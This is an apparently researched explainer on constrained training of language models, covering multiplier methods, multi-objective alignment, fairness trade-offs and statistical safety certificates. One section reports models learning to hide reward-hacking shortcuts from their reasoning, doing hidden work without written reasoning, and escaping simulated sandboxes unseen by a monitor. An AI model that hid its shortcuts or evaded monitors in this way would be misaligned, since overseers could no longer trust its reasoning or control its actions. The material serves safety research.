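A hint test produces a number that could become a constraint. Suppose the screening assistant changes its recommendation in 200 cases because of a note saying that the recruiter knows the applicant. If its reasoning mentions the note in 150 of those cases, it acknowledges the note 75% of the time. Its provider might want 95%.

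### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a Google training run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

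During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts not mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone judging the run by the model's wording would have seen a large improvement, even though its behavior got worse. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, after the 26% rise, 1,260 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801.

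The rewards explain why this can happen. Imagine a coding task on which an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns one point, and the penalty takes away half a point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| Conduct | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
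| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As intended, the penalty gives an honest attempt a higher reward than a shortcut the model mentions in its reasoning, but a shortcut it doesn't mention gets the highest reward. The model learns to hide shortcuts without needing any plan to deceive. Some of its early attempts leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, and training makes such attempts more common. Because the penalty applies only to shortcuts that appear in the reasoning, the reasoning becomes less reliable evidence of what the model did.

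Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence, though from only two runs, that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a shortcut that passes the tests earns reward with or without the penalty. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

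Hiding the reasoning from the grader reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Korbak and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions an AISI experiment in which a penalty on drift from the reference model, of the kind most RLHF includes, led to unfaithful reasoning. One possible explanation is that a reference model rarely writes about cheating, so a trained model that cheats can stay close to it by not writing about cheating either.

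Korbak and colleagues do not rule out training on reasoning altogether. They note that it could lead models to reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

### Whether an explicit limit would have helped

Suppose Google had required that at most 2% of the reasoning texts mention a shortcut. A model that always took shortcuts and never mentioned them would meet this limit, and with the rewards in the table it would be the best model that did. The multiplier would rise until mentions fell to 2%, so the constraint would enforce the wrong requirement more reliably than a fixed penalty. The constraint's one advantage is that the pressure stops growing once the model meets the limit.

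A limit on the shortcuts themselves would be better. The grader would examine only the solution, not the reasoning, for example with hidden tests. If these tests caught 80% of shortcuts and those caught earned no point, a shortcut would score 0.2 on average whether or not the reasoning mentioned it, so an honest attempt would score highest. A fixed penalty on detected shortcuts would help in much the same way, so the choice between a penalty and a constraint matters less here than what is measured. Either way, training could still favour the kinds of shortcut that the hidden tests miss.

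The developer could instead require the reasoning to mention at least 95% of shortcuts. A model could meet this requirement by writing "this may be a shortcut" every time, so the developer would also need to limit false mentions, just as limits on refusal must cover both safe and unsafe prompts. The developer would also need to know which solutions contain a shortcut, so it could train only on the kinds it can already detect. Hint tests have the same weakness. Training might teach the screening assistant to acknowledge recruiters' notes 95% of the time, up from 75%, but it might still not mention an applicant's age or nationality.

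### Models that need their written reasoning less

Reasoning also becomes weaker evidence as models learn to work without it or control its content. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

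*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model works out this way.

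AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do on request, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use. Models' control over their reasoning has improved quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control as reassuring for safety. Davies and Bearman report that by September, OpenAI had found substantially higher control in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors.

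In another test, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result suggests that readable reasoning is becoming more valuable, because watching actions alone is becoming less reliable, but the test did not include monitors that could read the reasoning.

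In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning. Models can do more without written reasoning as pretraining lowers their perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text. A model that gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the three tokens that actually come next has a perplexity of about 1.4, and perfect prediction would give 1. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase what it can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

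Part of the problem for constrained training arises before fine-tuning begins. If a model can already solve a task without writing out its steps, a developer cannot make it need those steps again by adding a limit on reasoning during fine-tuning.

A limit set relative to an earlier model can also be misleading. Davies and Bearman report that Google found Gemini 4 Argon no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for reasoning length. But according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this kind of control than any current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

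### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, make the best case for training on reasoning directly. They reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, as measured by mutual information. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, this is the average of

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where the bottom line is the answer's probability before anyone knows the reasoning. If the screening assistant recommends an applicant half the time overall, but 95% of the time after a particular piece of reasoning, a recommendation that follows that reasoning contributes $\ln(0.95/0.5) \approx 0.64$. Reasoning that makes no difference to the answer contributes zero.

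In tests, the method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models that had not been degraded. It is not constrained training, because it maximises mutual information without setting a threshold. A developer could add a constraint by requiring a minimum level of mutual information, but would have to justify the level chosen.

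Bakker and Anwar (2026) stress in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the reward uses no labels and no monitor, so a developer can still use a monitor as a separate test afterwards. However, if the assistant wrote only "I will reject this applicant" and then did so, its reasoning would be highly informative about the answer but would hide the grounds for it. Reasoning in a private code could also score well. The results are promising evidence that developers can repair some damage, but they do not show that high mutual information guarantees faithful reasoning.

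### Which measures to keep for testing

A transparency measure is suitable for training when the developer can check it against facts that the model does not control. Calibration and citations meet this condition reasonably well. So does the earlier test of whether recruiters can predict the effect of removing a qualification, because the provider can remove the qualification and rerun the screening assistant. Training on this test rewards explanations that help recruiters predict what the assistant does, so a persuasive but false explanation should score badly.

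Monitors that read a model's reasoning, and hint tests that check whether the reasoning mentions a hint the model used, are better kept for testing rather than used in training, because their value depends on the model having had no reason to adapt to them. Davies and Bearman recommend running faithfulness tests before and after the later stages of training to show whether those stages made the reasoning less reliable.

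Even testing creates some pressure if the developer acts on the results. Korbak and colleagues warn that using a monitor to find and fix faults in training could, over many runs, favour less open reasoning. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one the monitor flags least often, that version may be the one that cheats least or the one that mentions cheating least in its reasoning. The developer has to inspect the solutions themselves to find out which.

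## Meeting several requirements at once

The screening assistant has to meet limits on harm, unequal treatment, hidden instructions and unclear reports in a single model. The Lagrangian extends to this case by giving each requirement its own threshold $c_i$ and its own multiplier $\lambda_i$:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \ell(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\,\big(h_i(\theta) - c_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

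Each multiplier follows the update rule for a single limit, using only the measurement for its own limit. An acceptable model must meet every limit, so adding a limit can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it.

### What tightening a limit costs

Suppose the most helpful available model scores 80, with 5% harmful answers and a gender gap of 7 points. Reducing harm by $a$ percentage points and the gap by $b$ points lowers the best achievable score by

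$$\frac{a^2 + ab + b^2}{10}$$

A 2% limit on harm and a 5-point limit on the gap require $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, so the best helpfulness score falls by 1.9 points, to 78.1. The multipliers at this solution are the rates at which helpfulness falls as each limit is tightened. Helpfulness falls by $(2a+b)/10 = 0.8$ points per percentage point for the harm limit and $(a+2b)/10 = 0.7$ for the gap limit. These rates are only approximate for larger changes, so tightening the harm limit from 2% to 1% lowers helpfulness by 0.9 points instead of 0.8.

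The limits also affect each other. With the harm limit alone, the best model's gender gap would widen from 7 points to 8.5. If the provider tightens the gap limit from 5 points to 4, the multiplier on the harm limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A limit that the model meets with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, because tightening it slightly doesn't worsen the training objective.

These multipliers reliably predict the effect of changing a limit only when there is no duality gap. In the earlier choice between models A, B and C, tightening the limit from 2% to 1.9% would rule out B and leave C, which would lose 4 points. The multiplier of 2.8 per percentage point predicts a loss of only 0.28 points.

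### L3Ms and the logarithmic barrier

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) combines instruction fine-tuning with minimum average scores for properties such as harmlessness. It replaces learned multipliers with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as an average score falls towards its minimum. If the score exceeds the minimum by a margin $s$, the barrier adds $-\mu \ln s$ to the loss. The barrier continues as a straight line when the score is very close to the minimum or below it, so training can start from a model that doesn't yet meet the minimum. The barrier's strength $\mu$ shrinks during training.

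With $k$ limits, the barrier gives each one an effective multiplier of

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(s,\ \mu^2)}$$

With two limits and $\mu = 0.1$, a limit met with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 0.1, and a violated limit has a weight of 5. When $\mu$ falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.01 and 50, so influence shifts from satisfied limits to violated ones.

This schedule removes the dual step size, but a growing weight is no longer a sign of infeasibility. The weight on a violated limit grows as $\mu$ shrinks, whether or not any model can meet the limit. Two violated limits also get the same weight, even if the model narrowly misses one and badly misses the other.

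Dhillon and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, with at most two limits at a time. In ten runs they set a minimum and a maximum average answer length, and all ten averages fell within the range. For example, a range of 50 to 100 tokens produced an average of 81. The loss on the main task was between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 without limits. Because the limits apply to averages, individual answers could still be too long or too short.

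Dhillon and colleagues then required minimum scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Barriers and learned multipliers both met the limits, but the multipliers overshot them and gave a slightly higher task loss, 0.822 to 0.825 against 0.814 to 0.820 in the three combinations where both were tried. They also found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the step size. Ramirez and colleagues found that a wide range of step sizes worked for a small classifier, but this may not carry over to language models. The barrier has no guarantee of convergence here either.

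### Meta's panel of judges

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, describe a method from Meta called constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), which does without multipliers. It divides prompts into five tasks, such as general chat, mathematics and coding, and requests with harmful intent. Each task has its own set of judges, which are either simple programs or language models, and one of three reward models, so some tasks share a reward model. A training step works as follows:

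1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The judges for that task pass or fail each answer.
3. An answer that fails any judge counts as a violation, however well it does with the others.
4. Training makes passing answers with high rewards more likely.

The researchers compared three versions of the last step. CRPG gives failing answers a reward of zero, CRRAFT trains only on the best passing answer, and CODPO trains on pairs made up of the best passing answer and the worst failing one. All three started from the same version of Llama 3 70B:

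| Model | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3% | 16% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 3% | 12% |
| CRPG | 5% | 4% |
| CRRAFT | 2% | 12% |
| CODPO | 1% | 24% |

The training problem requires every answer to follow the safety rules, but every version still produced violations. The version with the fewest violations refused harmless requests most often, and the one with the fewest false refusals violated the rules more often than the model it started from. A provider that had to keep violations to 2% and false refusals to 10% could not release any of these models.

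The judges did prevent one severe failure. After ordinary RLHF, the model solved only 0.6% of the problems in a programming test without worked examples, compared with 76% after CRPG. Without the judges, CRPG's results on such tests also fell sharply after 180 steps.

Conflicts between judges are harder to see in CGPO than in methods that use multipliers. If no answer to a prompt passes every judge, CODPO skips the prompt. CRRAFT first tries a stored reference answer and skips the prompt if that fails too. A developer should therefore count the skipped prompts, because the requirements may conflict on them. The developer also still chooses a fixed weight for each task when combining the updates.

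### Three limits with separate multipliers

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that the usual way of combining scores can distort the multipliers. They adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

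Suppose two scores have equal weights of 0.5 but standard deviations of 10 and 1. If the trainer adds the weighted scores and then standardises the sum, the first score has ten times as much influence as the second. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the sum, which changes the influence of every other score. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each score separately before applying the multipliers. The multipliers then control the relative influence of the limits as intended, but they no longer measure how much the original objective would change if a limit were relaxed slightly.

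In a driving test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. It had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction, each at least 99% of the time:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% |
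| Three limits, scores combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| Three limits, scores standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |

Of these methods, the new one came closest to the three targets but missed them all. Its rates were only 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7% in artificial scenes that tested how well the model recovers from errors. The experiment supports using multipliers rather than the fixed weights tried.

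The same method also worked on school mathematics, where the objective was to keep responses short and the limits covered correctness, format and whether the final answer was a whole number. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right with responses averaging 257 tokens. An earlier method for combining several rewards produced responses half as long but got 76.8% right.

### When one requirement undermines another

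How well training meets several requirements at once depends on the model as well as the method. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared their own way of combining objectives with nine established ones, including Lagrange multipliers. They trained three small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and only one used Qwen3-1.7B.

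They explain the pattern with covariance, which is positive when two scores tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A small training step improves an objective $r_m$ if its covariance with the combined score is positive:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(r_m,\ \sum_j w_j r_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j) > 0$$

Suppose accuracy has a covariance of 0.10 with itself and −0.15 with brevity. If both weights are 1, the weighted sum is −0.05, so training makes the model less accurate. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises the sum to +0.05, so training makes the model more accurate. But the rule describes only one training step, and Lu and Jiang found large drops in accuracy even where negative covariances were rare.

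A measure can improve because a model's output has become less useful. In one summarization test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, but their coverage of its content fell from 24% to 5%. A provider that limited only unfaithful statements would have counted this as an improvement.

### Thresholds applied while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which applies limits during generation without changing the model's parameters. The method is based on the idea that a secondary quality often needs only to be good enough. In one test, GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers harmless when they scored above −12 on a harmlessness model, so SITAlign sets a threshold there instead of maximizing the score.

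At each step, SITAlign considers ten possible next tokens. It estimates how each would affect the finished answer by sampling continuations and scoring them. It then calculates the multipliers with a single approximate formula, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long. Finally, it changes the probability of each token $z$ according to

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i Q_i(z)\Big)$$

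where $Q_i(z)$ is the estimated final score on quality $i$, and the main objective has a fixed $\lambda$ of 1. Even one continuation per candidate means 2,000 continuations for a 200-token answer.

SITAlign's formula allows many limits, but each of the three tests used only one, on harmlessness, humour or faithfulness. With a limit on harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted combination, though that method did better on harmlessness. The limit required SITAlign to win or tie on harmlessness in at least 50% of comparisons with a baseline, so meeting it does not show that the absolute level of harm is acceptable.

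A later method, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, again works during training. It maximises one objective while requiring the others to meet minimum levels, and it learns directly from pairs of answers without scoring each answer separately.

### How many requirements researchers have combined

| Source | Limits tested together | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Dhillon and colleagues | 2 | Minimum and maximum length, or helpfulness and harmlessness |
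| Xu, Helenowski and colleagues | 6 kinds of judge across 5 tasks | Style, false refusals, exact instructions, mathematics and code, facts, safety |
| Girgis and colleagues | 3 | Correctness, format and whole-number answers, or three driving rules |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* | 1 | Harmlessness, humour or faithfulness |

None of these studies covers safety, fairness, robustness and transparency together, and none sets a limit on differences between groups. Meta's system comes closest, with a task that includes hostile prompts and a judge that checks facts. But its judges vary by task, so no answer had to satisfy all six. Using more limits also doesn't necessarily mean covering more requirements. Hounie and colleagues used a separate limit for every training example, but in their safety test all of those limits concerned refusals.

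### Requirements that cannot all hold

Each limit may be achievable alone even if no model meets all of them. Suppose the provider of the screening assistant can train only two models, one with 0.08% harmful reports and a gender gap of 7 points, and the other with 0.2% and 3 points. Neither model meets both a 0.1% limit on harmful reports and a 5-point limit on the gender gap. A better model or more data might solve that problem, but some combinations of fairness requirements conflict mathematically, and better training alone can't remove that conflict.

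Suppose the provider wants three rates to be equal for groups A and B:

- **Precision:** the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.
- **False-negative rate:** the share of qualified applicants whom the assistant misses.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends.

Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 50% are qualified in group A and 20% in group B. These shares are the base rates. If precision is 80% and the assistant misses 20% of qualified applicants in both groups, the remaining numbers follow:

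| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| All recommended | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 100 | 40 |
| All unqualified | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unqualified applicant in group A is four times as likely to get a recommendation as an unqualified applicant in group B. If the provider raises group B's false-positive rate to 20%, the assistant recommends 160 unqualified applicants from group B along with the 160 qualified ones, and precision for that group drops to 50%.

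The general relation, for a base rate $p$, is

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{false-negative rate})$$

If precision and the false-negative rate are the same for both groups, the false-positive rates can match only if the base rates match, the assistant never recommends an unqualified applicant, or it never recommends a qualified one, which would make it useless. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in work on predicting reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups for both positive cases and negative cases.

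The result rules out exact equality, but a more accurate assistant can still bring the differences between groups within a useful tolerance. If precision rises to 94% for both groups and the assistant still misses 20% of qualified applicants in each, the false-positive rates are about 5.1% and 1.3%. All three differences are then below 5 percentage points.

If the limits still can't all be met, the multipliers keep growing, and the compromise can depend on the dual step size for each limit. It isn't fair for a technical setting to influence which group bears more errors, so the provider should choose which measure has priority and explain why.

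### Relaxing the hardest limits

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, relax average limits in the way described earlier for single training examples. The developer chooses a cost $H(u)$ for the relaxations $u_i$, and training loosens each limit until a little more relaxation would cost as much as it gains in the main objective. Since the multiplier measures that gain, the balance is

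$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial u_i} = \lambda_i$$

In the example with multipliers of 0.8 and 0.7, suppose that relaxing the harm limit by $u_1$ and the gap limit by $u_2$ adds a penalty of $0.6(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$. Training would then relax the harm limit from 2% to about 2.54% and the gap limit from 5 points to about 5.46. The multipliers fall to 0.65 and 0.55, and helpfulness rises from 78.1 to about 78.8. Training relaxes the harm limit more because its multiplier was higher. If no model could meet the original limits, the same rule would relax them until some model could.

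If each unit of relaxation adds the same penalty, the balance fixes the multiplier in advance, and the method becomes a fixed-weight penalty as long as the model is at or over the original limit.

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon tested the method on image classifiers, not language models. In one experiment, several clients trained a shared model without pooling their data, and no client's loss was supposed to exceed the average by more than a set amount. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under strict limits and again under relaxed limits, then compared clients at the same rank. Across four settings, relaxing the limits improved accuracy at 77% to 94% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points. The largest drop in accuracy in each setting was between 9.1 and 23.3 points. Clients with more images from rare classes received larger relaxations. Some clients also exceeded the strict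 limits by more on test data than they exceeded the relaxed ones.

Whether a provider may accept such a relaxation depends on where the limit comes from. A provider that trains to 0.08% harmful reports to stay below a required 0.1% can give up some of that margin. If the provider chose 0.1% as its reading of "appropriate", it can reconsider the figure, but must justify the new one by something other than the difficulty of training. If a law or regulator set the figure, only a body with the legal power to change it can authorise a relaxation. The provider can enforce the required level in training by making the penalty for relaxing the limit beyond that level prohibitive.

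The multipliers can still inform such a decision. A regulator might want to know that allowing one more percentage point of harm would raise helpfulness by 0.8 points, but that figure does not show whether the people harmed would accept the exchange. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) presents a way to search for the model and the limits together when the limits were not set before training.

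### How general the method is

There is strong evidence that the algorithm itself is general, because researchers have used nearly the same multiplier update on problems involving harmful answers, group fairness, sparse networks, driving rules and mathematics.

Even so, the training settings need adjusting when they are reused. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues vary the limit on drift from the reference model and the number of answers per prompt by task. Girgis and colleagues had to change how GRPO combines scores before the multipliers worked properly.

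The measures and thresholds transfer much less. A harmlessness score of −12 means nothing on another reward model, and a 5-point gender gap can't be used to decide how clear a report should be. Each limit on the screening assistant also needs its own evidence, such as records of applicants' sex or tests with recruiters. After adding a limit, the provider has to check the old ones again, because the retrained model may no longer meet them.

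## Testing the trained model on data it has not seen

A model that meets its limits on the training prompts may exceed them on new ones, so the provider needs to test it on held-out data, which played no part in training or choosing the model. The provider can use the results to calculate a statistical certificate, which is a claim that a measured quantity is below its threshold, together with the chance that the claim is wrong and the assumptions behind it.

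### Algorithms that may find no solution

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build such a test into the training method. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, $g$, which is positive when a model breaks the limit, and a tolerated chance of failure, $\delta$. The algorithm $a$ must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

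where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm returns. With $\delta$ at 5%, a provider that repeated the whole procedure 100 times with fresh data should get a model over the limit about five times at most. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

If there is too little data to show that a model meets the limit, a Seldonian algorithm can return "no solution found" instead of a model. Because this result never counts as a failure, an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the requirement. Developers should therefore also report how often their algorithm returns a model.

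Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on two tasks much simpler than writing text. The first was predicting the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. The second task was adjusting insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. A standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

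### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine Safe RLHF with the version of the framework that Thomas et al. (2019) published in *Science*. In their method, HC-RLHF, $g$ is the model's average cost minus a threshold $\tau$. The method has four steps:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
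2. The developer trains a model on the training set with a Lagrange multiplier, under a limit stricter than $\tau$.
3. The trained model answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on $g$. If it is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The bound comes from Student's t-test:

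$$U = \bar{g} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers, $\bar{g}$ is their average cost minus $\tau$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs. The factor $t$ depends on $m$ and the tolerated chance of failure, and is about 1.28 for 4,000 answers and a 10% chance. Suppose $\tau$ is zero and the costs of 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 8. The margin is then 1.28 × 8/√4,000 ≈ 0.16. A model with an average cost of −0.5 passes because $U$ is −0.34, while one with an average of −0.1 fails because $U$ is 0.06.

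The published pseudocode does not subtract $\tau$. This makes no difference when $\tau$ is zero, but with $\tau = -4$, a developer who copied the pseudocode could release a model with an average cost of −1.

Training under the limit $\tau$ itself would often produce a model that narrowly fails the test. During training, the developer measures many versions of the model on the same data, so some versions look safer than they are. HC-RLHF therefore requires

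$$\text{average cost} + K s \le \tau$$

where $K$ combines the uncertainty of a training batch, multiplied by four, with that of the safety set, multiplied by two. With 32 answers in a batch and 4,000 in the safety set, $K$ is about 0.97. If the standard deviation is again 8, training aims for an average cost below −7.7, although an average of −0.17 would pass the test. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors of four and two by experiment. The proof doesn't depend on them, because it uses only the final test.

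The algorithm fails only if it returns a model with $g > 0$, and it returns a model only if $U \le 0$. Every failure therefore requires the true value $g$ to exceed its upper confidence bound $U$. The safety set was not used in training, so its costs are an independent sample of the finished model's behaviour, and a valid bound lies below the true value with probability at most $\delta$.

This limits how often the procedure releases an unsafe model, not the share of released models that are unsafe. Suppose a developer runs HC-RLHF 100 times with $\delta$ at 10%. Ninety runs produce models just over the limit, and about nine of these models pass the test by luck. The other ten runs produce very safe models, which all pass. The procedure has failed in about 9% of runs, but nearly half of the 19 released models are over the limit.

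### The evidence from HC-RLHF's experiments

Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate with Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran 30 trials with a limit of zero and $\delta$ at 10%. Each trial used a different resample of 1,000 training examples, and they checked the results on a large held-out dataset. No trial returned an unsafe model.

Thirty trials without a failure are reasonable evidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, because a procedure that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of producing that result. They are weak evidence that the rate is below 5%, since a procedure that failed 5% of the time would get through 30 trials without a failure about one time in five. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. The trials also drew on the same data, so they were not fully independent.

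More importantly, every model passed the safety test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and a safety set of 4,000. Chittepu and colleagues trained one model with each method at each of five thresholds and checked whether its average cost was within the limit:

| Threshold | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
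|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

They acknowledge that a single trial per threshold cannot establish a failure rate. The difference at the −9 and −12 thresholds may come entirely from HC-RLHF's stricter training limit, which a developer could also use with Safe RLHF.

The stricter limit did not seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30%. Since a stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable helpfulness, this advantage probably comes from another difference in training.

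HC-RLHF also certifies only the average cost, so it allows the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. A provider that has promised a maximum share of harmful answers needs to test that share directly.

### How many tests a harm rate requires

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, and reviewers judge its answers to $n$ independent prompts. The chance that they find no harmful answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

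$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 4,000 tests and no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.075%. To lower it to one in a million, the provider needs about 3 million tests without a harmful answer. At one minute per answer, reviewers would spend 50,000 hours checking them. The screening assistant would take 15 years to write 3 million reports.

This calculation does not depend on the model's size, because once training has ended, each test has a fixed chance of producing a harmful answer. However, the result applies only to the model tested, not to a retrained version.

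The assistant's limit of 0.1% is far easier to test than one in a million. The provider can require a test with no harmful reports, or run a longer one and allow a few:

| Harmful reports allowed | Tests needed for a 95% upper bound of 0.1% | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 32% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% |

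Even an assistant with half the permitted harm rate would usually fail the shortest test. The provider should therefore choose the test's length before testing starts. If it extends the test whenever a harmful report appears, an assistant over the limit gets several chances to pass, and the 95% figure no longer holds.

### Independent prompts and well-behaved averages

These figures assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the prompts the system will receive in use. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this is rarely true of language-model tests, because their questions are often related. Suppose a provider writes 40 prompts and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the 4,000 results contain only 40 independent ones, and the upper bound after a test with no failures is 7.2% instead of 0.075%.

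That paper mainly criticizes reliance on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds that the average of a large enough independent sample approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). HC-RLHF's t-test uses this approximation, which is very inaccurate for rare events. If none of the tested answers is harmful, the measured harm rate and its standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly zero, even after only 40 tests. The formula based on $(1-p)^n$ avoids this error.

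For costs on a continuous scale, Chittepu and colleagues offer a second bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need a bell curve. It requires only that every cost lies between known limits $a$ and $b$:

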